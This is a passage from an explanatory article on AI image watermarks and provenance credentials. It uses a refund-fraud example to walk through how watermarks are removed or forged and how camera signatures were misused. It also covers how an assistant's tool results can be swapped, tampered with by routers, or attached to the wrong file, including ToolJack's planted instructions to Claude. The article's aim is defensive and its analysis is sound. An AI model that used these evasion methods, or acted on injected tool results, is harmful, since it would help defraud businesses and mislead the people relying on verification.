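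They generated 20 images with Google's Imagen 3, applied nine attacks to them, and asked Gemini in its fast mode whether the watermark was present. MarkNull succeeded on every image and scored 3.87 on the paper's combined measure of image quality, where higher is better. A faster variant, which takes half a second per image, also succeeded on every image and scored 3.70. Six earlier attacks did too, with quality scores from 1.21 to 3.66. The remaining attack, a simple form of regeneration using a variational autoencoder (a network that compresses a picture and reconstructs it), removed the mark from none of the images.

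A milder version of MarkNull also succeeded every time. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how closely the altered picture matches the original, was 25.36 decibels, or a typical error of about 14 brightness levels out of 255. Someone comparing the two pictures side by side might see a difference, but the shop receives only one of them.

Success on all 20 images shows that the attack usually works under these conditions, but not that it always does. An attack that works 86 percent of the time, which would be enough for a fraudster, would still succeed on all 20 images in about one in 20 such tests.

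Using Gemini as the judge is a bigger worry than the sample size, because The Intercept's experience shows that Gemini's reports on its detector can be unreliable. If Gemini had skipped the check and answered that there was no watermark, the attack would have looked successful. But Gemini still found the watermark in all 20 images from the failed attack, so it can't have been missing every watermark. That failure also fits Gowal and colleagues' account of which attacks they had prepared for. Still, 20 images from one generator, with prompts from a research collection, are weak evidence about damage photos or whatever decoder Google runs now.

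Cao and colleagues also attacked watermarks from the research literature, but those results are harder to interpret. Eight of these watermarks carry a message in bits, and attacks on them are usually measured by bit accuracy, the share of bits the decoder reads correctly. Random guessing gives 50 percent, and MarkNull reduced the average to 53.14 percent. *LiBRA* (2026), another removal paper, warns that such averages can hide failed attacks. If the decoder read every bit correctly in half the images and every bit wrongly in the other half, the average would be 50 percent, yet a detector that looked for either pattern would catch them all. One earlier attack on a video watermark reduced accuracy to 17 percent, and Cao and colleagues point out that flipping the bits recovers about 83 percent of the message. After MarkNull, accuracy on the eight schemes ranged from 41.55 to 64.93 percent. The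 average distance from chance was about 7 points, more than the 3 points suggested by the overall average. On a ninth scheme, which carries no message, the detector still found the watermark in 43 percent of attacked images.

Much less evidence supports an earlier claim about SynthID. In April 2026, a developer using the name Aloshdenny published a project that purported to reverse-engineer the watermarking system. Google spokesperson Myriam Khan told The Verge that it was "incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks". The reporter, whose article also appears as TechYes' *Google synthid ai watermarking system reverse engineered*, had not tried the project and could not vouch for it, but doubted that an unskilled person could download it and start removing or adding marks.

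Google denied only that the tool can remove watermarks systematically, so it may still work on some pictures. The MarkNull result doesn't vindicate Aloshdenny, because an attack can remove a watermark without revealing how the watermark works, and MarkNull was built to do that. To settle the April dispute, somebody would have to run the project on a reasonable number of marked images and publish the detector's results before and after.

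### Checking a file before using it

An attacker who can query a detector can test whether removal worked. He can put the altered photo through a public checker, or ask an assistant that has one, and submit it to the shop only if the result is "not detected". Security researchers call a system that can be queried this way an oracle.

Suppose a crude alteration has a 20 percent chance of getting past the detector. A fraudster who submits one altered photo without testing it has an 80 percent chance of drawing attention to himself. If he can test ten versions first, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. If none passes, he submits nothing. The shop never sees his failures, provided that its detector gives the same results as the one he used for testing.

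Gemini's limit of about ten image checks a day would allow this. Query limits are much more effective against attacks that learn from the detector's answers over thousands of attempts. At ten checks a day, 10,000 queries would take one account almost three years. A hundred accounts would need only ten days, which is why Young and colleagues suggest restricting access to known partners as well as limiting the rate. Query limits have no effect on MarkNull, because it makes no queries.

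Young and colleagues advise against returning a confidence score, since an attacker can use it to see whether each change brings him closer to success. Their advice concerns forensic detectors, but the reasoning also applies to watermarks. An "unsure" result involves a trade-off because it warns an honest assistant that the score was close but also tells an attacker.

Companies can't simply keep their detectors private. Young and colleagues describe a California law, due to take effect in August 2026, that requires providers of generative AI to offer the public a tool for detecting their content. They recommend using several watermarks or unique keys before making a detector public. For instance, a company could have the public detector check for one watermark and reserve another for trusted partners. A photo altered to remove the first might then still carry the second.

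A customer can also use the shop's assistant to test whether a fake photo will pass. If the assistant tells him that his photo contains an AI watermark and invites him to try again, he learns what to fix. The shop can limit resubmissions and keep the tool's result out of the assistant's replies, although a prompt refund still reveals that the photo passed. Withholding the result also hurts honest customers, because someone whose photo the tool wrongly flagged can't contest a reason they don't know.

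### What removal does to the shop's estimate

In the batch of 10,000 damage photos from the previous section, 1,000 were AI-made and 500 of those had a readable watermark. The tool caught those 500, so a photo that passed had a 5.3 percent chance of being fake. That figure holds only if nobody removes a watermark.

Once the watermarks are removed, all 1,000 fakes in the batch of 10,000 damage photos pass, including the 500 that had a readable watermark. The tool also passes 8,991 genuine photos and wrongly flags the other nine.

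The shop's break-even point for human review was 6.7 percent. An assistant that relies on the 5.3 percent figure pays all 9,991 claims and loses 60,000 dollars on the fakes, while reviewing every claim would have cost about 40,000. Paying without review becomes the more expensive policy once about 142 of the 500 fraudsters with marked pictures, or 28 percent, remove the marks, because the risk then passes the break-even point.

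### Reporting absence with its cause

At this link, the tool should report a missing signal as "no information" about origin and add what it knows about why the signal is missing. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) similarly states that missing credentials "leave origin unresolved". Shivam reports that Anthropic also cautions that the absence of a watermark its models add to text doesn't prove that someone wrote the text without AI.

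Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from credentials, watermarks and fingerprints, and found that only 20 justified high confidence. Their scheme records "not detectable" separately from "no access", which covers errors in the checking service. If the credentials are missing, the watermark service is unreachable and the fingerprint check fails, the overall result is "indeterminate". They expect most files to end up without confirmed provenance until credentials become more common.

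For the lamp photo, a useful report might read: "The origin is unresolved. The check finished but covered only Google's watermark, and the claim form had already removed any credentials." If the service had timed out, the report would include that, and the assistant could try again. The report shouldn't include a guess that someone removed a mark on purpose. Cao and colleagues found a possible way to detect removal by rebuilding a picture with a diffusion model and measuring how much it changes. Attacked images generally changed more, and for one watermark the method caught over 90 percent of them. But they compared attacked images with untouched watermarked images, not genuine phone photos, so a shop couldn't know how many honest customers it would accuse.

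A missing watermark is still informative in some uses. A picture editor sorting an archive that nobody has tampered with can reasonably let it lower her estimate, as the 5.3 percent calculation did. A customer asking for money has a reason to remove the mark, so the shop should leave its estimate at 10 percent. It shouldn't raise the estimate either, because most customers with a broken lamp will send a photo that never had provenance data. Young and colleagues worry that people will distrust authentic pictures merely because they lack such data.

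## When the signal is forged or two signals disagree

Stripping a watermark leaves the assistant without evidence, while forging a signal gives it false evidence, which it has more reason to trust because the tool reports a positive finding. Forgery can make a real photo look AI-generated, so that people reject it, or make an AI-generated picture look like a real photo, so that people accept it.

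In the refund case, the customer would attach credentials to his generated picture that falsely identify it as a camera photo. The assistant would then pay the 60 dollars on what looks like much better evidence than "no watermark found". Making a real photo look AI-generated helps someone the photo harms. Suppose a buyer posts a picture of a lamp that caught fire, and the seller wants it removed. If the seller adds an AI watermark to a copy and reports the picture, a platform's assistant might label it as fake or take it down. But the seller can't change the buyer's upload, so he has to get the assistant to check his copy. This would be easier with a news photo that has been reposted hundreds of times, where nobody knows which copy came first.

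### Making a real photo look generated

The easiest method, described by Young and colleagues, requires no forgery. An attacker uploads a genuine photo to an AI editor and has it erase or fill in a minor detail. The editor adds its watermark and signs credentials that accurately record that AI modified part of the picture. If a checking tool reports only the watermark, people may conclude that the whole scene is fake. Young and colleagues suggest showing a thumbnail of the original and the region that changed, information that an assistant also needs.

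An attacker can even discredit a photo without altering it. He can generate a similar picture, let a detector correctly identify it as AI-made, and present that result as if it applied to the original.

Many watermarks from the research literature can be forged. Some use a secret key to choose the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. To check a picture, the detector runs the diffusion process backwards to recover roughly the starting noise, then tests this against the key. But anyone can run the process backwards with a similar public model, so a forger doesn't need the key. He can recover the noise from a single watermarked picture and generate a new picture from it, which researchers call reprompting. Or he can make small changes to a real photo until running the process backwards gives that noise, which they call imprinting.

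*PP-Mark* (2026) tested imprinting on two such watermarks, using 100 pairs of a marked picture and a target picture. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the detector for the Tree-Ring watermark accepted 92 to 97 percent of the forgeries, and the detector for Gaussian Shading accepted all of them. The conditions favoured the forger, who used the same model as the generator. The detector for the new watermark that *PP-Mark* proposes accepted fewer than 1 percent of forgeries, but the imprints in that comparison came from pictures marked with the two older schemes. This shows that the new detector ignores other schemes' marks, but it is little evidence of how the detector would handle a forgery made from a picture with the new mark.

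SynthID works differently, because its encoder marks the finished picture. To forge the watermark, an attacker would have to isolate the changes the encoder made and add them to another picture. Gowal and colleagues note that attacks are much easier for someone who has both the marked and unmarked versions of a picture. As a partial defence, they made the watermark depend on the picture's content, and trained the system to reduce the chance that a watermark taken from one picture works on another. They also suggest accepting a watermark only if the picture matches a stored fingerprint of a picture the company's models produced.

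Neither measure stops the attacker who uses the AI editor, because the company's own encoder computes the correct mark for the edited photo, and the company may well store a fingerprint of it too.

### Making a generated picture look real

In September 2025, Adam Horshack, a contributor to the website Nikon Rumors, got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign a picture it hadn't taken. Videomaker's *Nikon announces temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service* describes how he photographed a graphic with another Z6 III that couldn't sign pictures, then moved the memory card to the one that could. There he used the multiple-exposure mode to combine the photo with a blank shot taken with the lens cap on. The result looked just like the original photo but had the second camera's signature. The online checking tool of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes Content Credentials, passed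 it as genuine.

Horshack then did the same with an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he first converted the picture into Nikon's own file format, so the camera signed an exact digital copy rather than a photo of a screen.

This was itself a confused-deputy attack, with the camera as the deputy. Horshack didn't have the camera's signing key and had no right to Nikon's signature on an imported picture, but the camera used its key to sign the file he supplied.

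Nikon paused the service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. But the pause only stopped new users from installing certificates, as PetaPixel points out, and other checking sites still accepted the falsified images, according to heise online's *Photo news*. A shop would therefore have been protected only if its verification tool had stopped trusting those certificates.

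Young and colleagues describe an attack that raises the same problem. The attacker strips the manifest and watermark from an AI picture, takes a screen capture, and signs the capture with a certificate stolen from someone's device, adding a statement that a camera took it. A tool will reject the file if somebody has reported the theft and the tool's list of trusted signers is up to date. Otherwise, it will show the false statement as valid.

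Credentials from phones deserve more weight than those from PCs. Hardware can stop an attacker from copying a signing key, but often does little to stop an unauthorised program from using it. A PC's owner can usually modify any program, including the one that writes the manifest, while phones can check that this program is running unmodified. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard lets certificates show how secure the signing device is, so an assistant could take this into account.

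A customer might also change only the photo's date, to claim for a lamp that broke years ago. Ordinary photo metadata is unsigned, so anyone can edit the date. Young and colleagues' solution is for the tool to ignore all unsigned metadata.

### Valid credentials on a watermarked picture

The C2PA standard doesn't require signers to disclose that AI generated a picture, so an attacker may not need to trick a camera or steal a certificate. In March 2026, *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* showed that this can produce an "Integrity Clash", in which a file has valid credentials that describe human editing but a watermark in its pixels identifies it as AI-generated.

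The researchers generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL and marked them with Pixel Seal, an invisible watermark from Meta. They then wrote two manifests. The accurate one recorded that an AI model had created the picture. The misleading one recorded an edit in "PhotoEditor/2.0" and left out the source type field. They signed both with the same key, and both signatures were valid. The researchers didn't have to break any cryptography, because a signature shows who signed a manifest and that nobody has changed it since, whether or not its contents are true.

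The researchers say the two manifests differ only by one omitted field. But in the basic version of the experiment nobody had edited the picture, so the misleading manifest also contained a false statement. A manifest could mislead by omission alone if someone opened an AI picture in a program such as Photoshop, made a small edit, and exported it with credentials that truthfully recorded the edit. The researchers describe this method but made their own files with a programming library.

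Researchers submitted the same picture to the public Content Credentials Verify website with two different manifests. The site described it as AI-generated with the honest manifest and as human-edited with the misleading one. Its only warning was that it didn't recognise the issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate. The site didn't check for a watermark.

The researchers' solution is an audit that compares the two signals. It checks whether the file has a valid manifest, whether the manifest discloses AI, and whether the detector reads more than 75 percent of the watermark's 256 bits correctly. It then assigns the file to one of five categories:

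| Credentials | AI watermark found | No AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, and disclose AI | Verified Synthetic | Authenticated Content |
| Valid, but don't disclose AI | Authenticated Fake | Authenticated Content |
| Missing or invalid | Fragile Provenance | Silent Zone |

They tested the audit on 3,500 files, 500 in each of seven conditions, and it classified every file correctly. One condition had neither signal, one had only the watermark, and one had the watermark and the honest manifest. The other four had the watermark and the misleading manifest, and differed in whether the picture was unaltered, compressed, cropped by 10 percent and resized, or put through a simulated screenshot.

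This perfect score mostly reflects the watermark detector's accuracy, since the audit only looks up the answer in the table once it has both signals. The detector could easily tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, reading at least 90 percent of the bits correctly in every marked picture and about half, the rate expected from guessing, in unmarked ones. The test used only one watermark, and nobody tried to remove it. All 500 pictures were AI-generated, so the reported false-positive rate of zero doesn't show how often the audit would wrongly flag an honest customer's signed camera photo.

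The biggest gap is files whose watermark has been removed. Suppose the refund fraudster removes the mark with an attack like MarkNull and signs the picture with the misleading manifest. The audit would classify it as "Authenticated Content", along with honest photographers' work. The researchers made no such files, and they acknowledge that the audit couldn't catch them and that such files may be more dangerous than files whose signals clash. They also argue that removing a watermark leaves an observable absence, but this is little help to the shop because a camera photo wouldn't normally have an AI watermark either.

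The audit also ignores the AI disclosure when it finds no watermark. If a picture with a signed AI disclosure in its credentials lost its watermark, the audit would therefore classify it as "Authenticated Content". An assistant that relied on this label would miss the disclosure.

A clash between signals doesn't prove fraud either. The honest customer who brightens his photo with an AI editor could cause one if he then crops it in another program that signs a manifest recording only the crop. This would count as an "Authenticated Fake" in the audit. When signals clash, spending 4 dollars on human review is more sensible than rejecting the claim automatically.

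Disagreements between watermarks and credentials may become more common as more generators use both. The Next Web reports that OpenAI began adding SynthID watermarks alongside credentials in May 2026. OpenAI's checking service leaves it to the assistant's developer to compare the two signals.

### Microsoft's table of confidence levels

In their report for Microsoft, Young and colleagues also combine several signals, but to answer the narrower question of whether a file is exactly the one somebody signed and whether the signer's statements are intact.

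In the assumed setup, a company generates and signs a picture on its own servers and keeps a copy of the manifest. The picture's watermark contains a reference number that leads to this copy, and the company also stores a fingerprint of the picture that leads to it. A checking tool can therefore look for a manifest in the file itself, through the watermark, or through the fingerprint. Each time it finds one, it compares the hash in the manifest with the hash of the file.

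Four of the table's 60 combinations show how this works:

| Manifest in the file | Manifest found through the watermark | Fingerprint check | Result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Matches the file | Leads to a manifest that matches the file | Match | High |
| Doesn't match the file | Matches the file | Leads to a manifest that matches the file | Match | High |
| Missing | Doesn't match the file | Finds a match, but its manifest is missing from the store | Indeterminate | Low |
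| Matches the file | No watermark detected | Finds no match | Media validates | High |

Suppose the fraudster removes the manifest from his generated lamp picture and changes nothing else. The watermark leads to the company's copy of the manifest, and the hashes match, so the tool can report with high confidence that this is the picture the company signed. If he instead attaches a manifest from a different file, that manifest fails the hash check, and the watermark still leads to the right one. Young and colleagues list this as a replacement attack.

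If a forger copies the watermark onto a real photo, the detector reads a valid reference number, but the number leads to another picture's manifest and the hashes don't match. The mismatch doesn't prove forgery, since cropping an AI picture also changes its hash. The fingerprint may help, because a lightly cropped picture usually still resembles the stored one. But in the table's example the fingerprint's manifest is missing, and Young and colleagues give two possible explanations, a forged watermark or a timeout. An assistant that received only "AI watermark detected" would have no warning of either.

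The last combination helps the refund fraudster most. He strips the watermark, alters the picture until its fingerprint no longer matches, and signs the result with a misleading manifest. The manifest matches the file because he made it for that file. If the tool trusts his certificate, it reports "High" confidence.

Of the 20 combinations with high confidence, 16 have a matching manifest in the file. In the other four, the watermark leads to one. A matching manifest gets the "High" rating regardless of the other checks' results, and Young and colleagues say that a tool that finds one needn't check the watermark or fingerprint. A tool that stopped there would miss any Integrity Clash. The table also has no row for a file whose own manifest matches but whose watermark leads to a manifest that doesn't, though Young and colleagues say the table isn't exhaustive.

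Their rating is still reasonable for the question they ask. "High" means that the file hasn't changed since signing and that the signer made the statements in the manifest. Microsoft can also vouch for the truth of those statements when it generates and signs a picture on its own servers, but not when the picture is signed on a stranger's laptop. An assistant could mistake "high confidence" for proof that the picture is genuine and make a payment based on it.

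Young and colleagues recommend that tools consider showing the public only high-confidence results and giving weaker signals to forensic investigators. This could prevent a forged watermark from discrediting a real photo. In the refund case, however, the tool might hide the one signal that contradicts a misleading manifest. A report like this would help the shop's assistant more: "The signer is on the trusted list, and the file is unchanged since signing. The credentials record an edit but not how the picture was made. An AI watermark is also present, so the signals conflict."

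### A detector that can answer "forged"

Most watermark detectors cannot report a forgery. They either accept it or reject it as unmarked, so the company never learns that someone is copying its watermark. *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes Tripwire-WM, a watermark that can reveal attempted forgeries.

Tripwire-WM builds on watermarks hidden in a diffusion model's starting noise, which is a long list of positive and negative numbers. The underlying schemes store the watermark in the pattern of plus and minus signs and leave the sizes of the numbers random. Tripwire-WM uses the sizes to store a 128-bit summary of what the picture shows. The generator makes and summarises a draft picture, then makes the final picture from noise with the same signs and the summary added. This increases the time per picture from 3 seconds to 6. A forger who transplants the noise also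 transplants the summary, so if the noise is moved from a picture of a cat to a photo of a burning lamp, the detector finds a valid watermark with a summary that describes a cat.

The detector can give four answers:

- "Watermarked" means that it found the watermark and the summary fits the picture.
- "Unwatermarked" means that it found no watermark.
- "Forged" means that it found the watermark, but the summary describes different content or someone appears to have replaced it.
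- "Unverified" means that it found the watermark but couldn't read the summary, usually because of heavy processing.

Only a "forged" result alerts the company, and the watermark also identifies which picture the forger copied. Wang and colleagues assume that the forger knows how the system works, can get marked pictures from the company's service, and may have a copy of its image model. They also assume that he doesn't have the secret key or the neural network that makes the summaries, and that he can't query the detector.

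In the tests of Tripwire-WM, forgers used the company's own model, which makes forgery easiest. Without added protection, 92 to 97 percent of reprompted pictures and at least 98 percent of imprinted photos passed the underlying watermark checks. On reprompted pictures made from everyday captions, Tripwire-WM accepted at most 1.8 percent and flagged about 94 percent as forged. It did worse on prompts written for Stable Diffusion, which were less like its training data. There it accepted 11 to 13 percent and flagged about 80 percent. It accepted none of the imprinted photos and flagged at least 98 percent, but each imprinting test had only 100 photos, so the true acceptance rate could be as high as about 3 percent.

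An earlier method, from *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026), checks the recovered noise for geometric distortions left by forgery. It works with existing watermarks. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of it on reprompted pictures made with the company's own model. One flagged at most 34 percent of these forgeries and wrongly flagged over 95 percent of genuine marked pictures after blurring. The other gave few false alarms but caught at most 29 percent of the forgeries.

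Tripwire-WM wrongly flagged up to 1 percent of genuine marked pictures, so most alerts could be false if forgeries are rare. If ten of 10,000 marked pictures were forged, as few as 8 percent of the alerts would be correct, so a platform shouldn't punish a user on that evidence.

A correct "forged" result also doesn't show that the picture is a real photo. An imprinted photo may be real, but a reprompted picture is AI-generated, though not by the company whose watermark it has. An assistant that receives "forged" should disregard the watermark and look for other evidence. The result also doesn't show whether camera credentials are false, so those require a separate check.

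The seller who wants to discredit the photo of the burning lamp could ask the company's generator for a picture of a burning lamp and imprint its watermark on the real photo. The summary can distinguish a dog from a cat but not one dog from another, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a forgery with similar content will pass. In the reprompting tests with Stable Diffusion prompts, the acceptance rate rose from 4 percent for the least similar tenth of prompt pairs to between 24 and 27 percent for the most similar. The zero acceptance rate for imprinted photos may therefore not hold against a forger who matches the subject.

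The network that makes the summaries must also stay secret. A forger who had it could make tiny changes to a reprompted picture so that its summary matched the stolen one, and the detector accepted 82.6 percent of such pictures. An extra check reduced this to zero, but Wang and colleagues warn that the check isn't guaranteed to stop a forger who adapts to it.

The detector's answers could also reveal how the network behaves, so Wang and colleagues say a public version would have to limit queries. If a company opened Tripwire-WM to everyone, as Google has done with its SynthID Detector, one of the assumptions behind these results would no longer hold. The tests allowed the forger no queries, so they don't show how strict the limit would need to be.

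## When an answer is altered or attached to the wrong file

Even if a detector reads every file correctly, the assistant can still get the verdict wrong. Before the detector's answer reaches the assistant, software can confuse it with the answer about another file, or an attacker can replace it. The file can also change after the check.

### Gemini's answers about the wrong file

*Warning*, Schenk's article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, describes a fault he found in Gemini in July 2026. Gemini first reported that a video he was investigating had a SynthID watermark, then reported in later chats that the video had none.

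To find the cause, he had Gemini generate a picture of a robot and turn it into a short video. He also used a phone photo of a fact-checker and a brief clip of the same person. In each of four separate chats, he uploaded a file, asked whether it had a SynthID watermark, then uploaded a second file and asked again.

| First file | Second file | Gemini's answer about the second file |
|---|---|---|
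| Real photo | AI picture | No watermark (wrong) |
| AI picture | Real photo | Watermark (wrong) |
| AI video | Real video | Watermark (wrong) |
| Real video | AI video | No watermark (wrong) |

In every chat, Gemini repeated its conclusion about the first file, even when the second file was a different type. In a fifth chat, it reported no watermark in an AI video because the first file had been an unmarked image. Several of Schenk's colleagues got the same result with other pictures and videos.

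After each question, Gemini briefly displayed a graphic indicating that it was contacting a detection tool. The detector may have given the right answer about the second file, which Gemini then failed to report. Schenk suspected that Gemini mixed up the results between calling the detector and replying, but this was conjecture. The software might instead have sent the first file to the detector twice, or the language model might have copied its own earlier reply. A user would see the same wrong answer in each case.

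Schenk advised people to start a new chat for each file. On 16 July, Google told Lead Stories that it had released a fix worldwide, and the site's tests appeared to confirm it. This was a product fault, and no one is known to have used it in an attack.

The same fault in the shop's assistant would have made the refund fraud very easy, though. The customer could first send a genuine photo of the box the lamp came in, and the tool would find no watermark. He could then send the generated picture of the cracked lamp with its watermark intact. The assistant would repeat "no watermark found" and pay him 60 dollars. He wouldn't need to remove the watermark or know how it works.

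If every fraudster did this, the check would be as useless to the shop as if they had all removed their watermarks. The assistant would also wrongly flag an honest customer's real photo of the damage if the customer had first sent the shop's own product picture and the shop had made that picture with AI. Google lets Gemini users select only one file at a time for verification, but that rule alone wouldn't prevent the fault, because Schenk also uploaded his files one after another.

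A mix-up between files might also explain one of the conflicting answers in The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026). In their first test, the reporters uploaded the doctored picture of the activist crying, a cropped copy of it, and the earlier photo in which she looks composed. Gemini reported finding Google's watermark in the first two. In the second test, it called her stoic. It may have been describing the earlier photo, or it may have misdescribed the picture it was asked about. In the third test, it reported that a SynthID check had found no sign of Google's AI.

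Google couldn't reproduce the first result and asked for the exact wording of the prompt, which the reporters hadn't kept. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the first answer was a false positive or the third a false negative. A record of which file the detector examined each time and what it returned would at least have shown whether the error came from the detector or the chatbot.

### False results inserted on the way

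An attacker who gets between the tool and the assistant can write any answer he likes. *ToolJack* (2026), a report by the security vendor Preamble, demonstrates this on Claude Desktop, an Anthropic program that can read web pages through a Chrome extension. The attacker first needs a program running on the victim's computer under the victim's account. That program steals login credentials, which the attacker uses to take the extension's place. Claude's requests for web pages then go to the attacker.

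In one test, the victim had four browser tabs open, and Claude instead reported two that the attacker had made up. Claude also summarised invented pages as if they came from well-known websites. The false results arrived through the normal channel in the normal format, and genuine results carried no signature, so Claude could not tell them apart.

Preamble's researcher also planted instructions in the false pages to make Claude run commands on the computer. Claude refused in dozens of attempts. This is encouraging, but much of what gave the attacks away was the instructions themselves, which a false "no watermark found" doesn't contain. Claude sometimes compared the planted claims with web search results. A search might expose an invented news story, but it can't reveal whether a customer's photo has a watermark.

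According to Preamble, Anthropic classified the finding as "Informative" and outside its threat model, because someone with that much access to a computer can already do as much harm by ordinary means. Preamble accepts this as reasonable. The same reasoning applies to the shop, since a fraudster who could run programs on its server might be able to issue himself a refund without the photo. ToolJack is therefore stronger evidence that an assistant will accept a false tool result than that a customer could easily insert one.

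An API router could alter an answer more easily. Many agents reach their language model through one of these services, which pass requests on to one or more model providers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, a 2026 paper on securing such routers, explains that every tool input and output passes through the router in plain text. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens another to the provider. When the shop's software forwards "watermark detected" to the model, a dishonest router could change it to "not detected".

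Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested tampering in the other direction, where the router alters the model's response. They used 400 malicious samples, at four levels of subtlety, against four coding agents. Without extra protection, the agents defended against none of them at any level. Lists of permitted commands and reviews by a language model helped, but not completely. Fu and colleagues also cite a survey of 428 routers in which nine, or about 2 percent, inserted malicious tool calls. A shop that had picked one of the nine would have had trouble noticing. These experiments involved code and commands, so they don't show how often anyone tampers with verification results.

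### Checking one file and using another

An answer can also arrive intact but be about the wrong file, because the file changed after the tool checked it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In its classic form, a program checks a file by name, an attacker makes that name point to a different file, and the program then opens the different file by the same name.

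A web link creates the same opportunity. Suppose the shop lets customers link to their photos, and the fraudster links to a page on his own website. The tool follows the link and receives a real, unwatermarked photo of the intact lamp. A few seconds later, the assistant opens the same link and receives the generated picture of the cracked lamp. The fraudster may not need to time the switch, because his site could recognise the tool's request and send the real photo only to the tool.

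The gap between checking a file and relying on the result is even longer on a platform that labels linked videos. If its assistant checks a video and labels the post "no AI watermark found", the video's owner can replace it a week later, and the post will still carry the label.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025) published the first study of this problem in agents based on language models, *Mind the Gap*. They took 66 office, travel and banking tasks from an existing test collection and examined the correct sequence of tool calls for each. In 56 tasks, an early step read something, such as an email or a calendar, and a later step relied on it staying the same.

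The most useful defence tested merged the check and the action into a single tool call, which removed the model's reasoning step between them. Combined with rewritten prompts and an automatic monitor, this shortened the average gap between check and action from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. The share of runs with a vulnerable sequence fell from 12 to 8 percent, a difference of only about three tasks out of 66. The monitor caught 25 percent of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions and 14 percent of those in the agent's own plans.

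In *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues studied agents that operate a web browser. One task was to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The page showed a price of $500 when the agent looked, then changed it to $700 before the agent clicked. All ten open-source agents failed this test. Three of them coped with pop-ups and moving buttons because they selected items by their identity on the page instead of their screen position, but this didn't help when only the item's price changed.

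Jiang and colleagues then added a program that watches the page while the agent plans and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. They tested it with one agent on 14 cases, with ten runs each. The agent failed at least once in every case without the program and never failed with it. A written warning to be careful about page changes made no measurable difference. About 0.13 seconds still passed between the final check and the click, compared with around ten seconds of planning.

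Neither study involved a photo or video swapped behind a link. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a review published in July 2026, lists only these two papers on the problem. A browser agent can't freeze a live page, but the shop can download the photo once, keep that copy, and give it to the tool, the assistant and any human reviewer. Later changes to the link then can't affect what any of them examines.

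### A signed answer record

The shop also needs to confirm that an answer belongs to the copy it kept. For this, the tool can return a signed record, which ordinary code checks before letting the assistant pay.

| Field | What the shop's code checks | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the file | It matches the hash of the photo stored with the claim | Using an answer about another photo, or about a version that has since changed |
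| Tool and version | Both are on the shop's approved list | Relying on an outdated tool, or one that looks for another company's watermark |
| Time | The answer is recent | Relying on a result that the tool would no longer give |
| Request number | The shop issued it for this claim and hasn't accepted an answer to it before | Reusing an answer from an earlier request |
| Result | The code reads it directly from the record | Relying on a model's mistaken account of it |
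| Signature | It is valid under the tool's public key | Accepting a record that someone has invented or altered |

Such a record would defeat the trick of sending a genuine photo first. The record for the photo of the box would contain that photo's hash, which wouldn't match the generated picture's, so the code would refuse to use the record.

The answer for an unchanged file can depend on when it was checked and which version of the tool checked it. Google's detector changed its answer to "Unsure" for the politicians' pictures after an update, and Nikon revoked certificates that had made falsified photos look valid. The shop therefore shouldn't accept last month's answer about an identical file.

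Most of the necessary parts already exist in a standard for signing web messages from the IETF, the body that develops internet standards. A server's signature can cover its response and a hash of the request, along with the time, an expiry date, a unique number and an identifier for the key. But if the shop sends the tool only a link, the request's hash covers the text of the link and not the photo behind it. The tool therefore has to compute a hash of the file it examined and include it in its answer.

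It also matters who signs. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) has the software that runs the tools sign a receipt for each call, using a key the model can't access. Ordinary code then compares the model's statements with the receipts. This can expose a model that misreports a result, but if the result was already false when it reached the software, the receipt will record the false version. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) similarly gives developers no way to sign a model's prose as a tool result.

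*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) has the service that receives the call sign the receipt instead, so that the agent, or the company running it, isn't the only source of evidence about what the agent did. In the shop's case, the verification company would sign the receipt on its own server. A router then couldn't change "detected" to "not detected" without invalidating the signature, as long as the shop's code checks the record itself and doesn't rely on what the model received.

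An attacker who can't forge a record may still be able to block it. Figuera acknowledges that missing receipts are a weakness of his scheme. If a record is missing or fails a check, the shop should treat the photo as unchecked, try again, and then pass the claim to a human reviewer. It shouldn't treat the failure as evidence of fraud, because a genuine photo would also fail the hash check if the claim form compressed it after the shop had computed the hash. An attacker could still disrupt the tool and force the shop to review every claim, but he wouldn't get an automatic refund.

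As with Content Credentials, a valid signature shows who issued the record and that it is intact, but not that the result is true. If the fraudster has stripped the watermark, the tool will correctly sign a "not detected" result, and every check in the table will pass. Basu makes the same point about mathematical proofs that a model ran correctly, because the model's answer can still be false. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) therefore reports whether a record is intact separately from whether the evidence supports the claim.

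A verification company that sells false answers can still put a valid signature on them, although the shop will then have evidence of what the company told it. A stolen signing key is worse, because the thief can sign false records and backdate them to before the theft. Figuera proposes publishing each receipt in a public log and relying on the log's time instead of the time the service recorded.

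A small shop may not need signatures. If its own code sends the stored photo directly to the tool over an encrypted connection, waits for the reply, and files the result under the photo's hash, the shop will avoid mix-ups like Gemini's unless the tool confuses two files. Signatures matter when the answer passes through someone else's software, or when the shop may later have to prove what the tool reported.

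Few shops could demand signed answers today. Preamble noted in March 2026 that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting assistants to tools, didn't require tools to sign their results. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that two of four AI vendors offered signatures for tool calls, but these protect the model's request to the tool, not the tool's reply. Figuera admits that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. Verification companies may have more reason than most, since their customers pay for reliable answers.

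## How readily assistants adopt a tool's wrong answer

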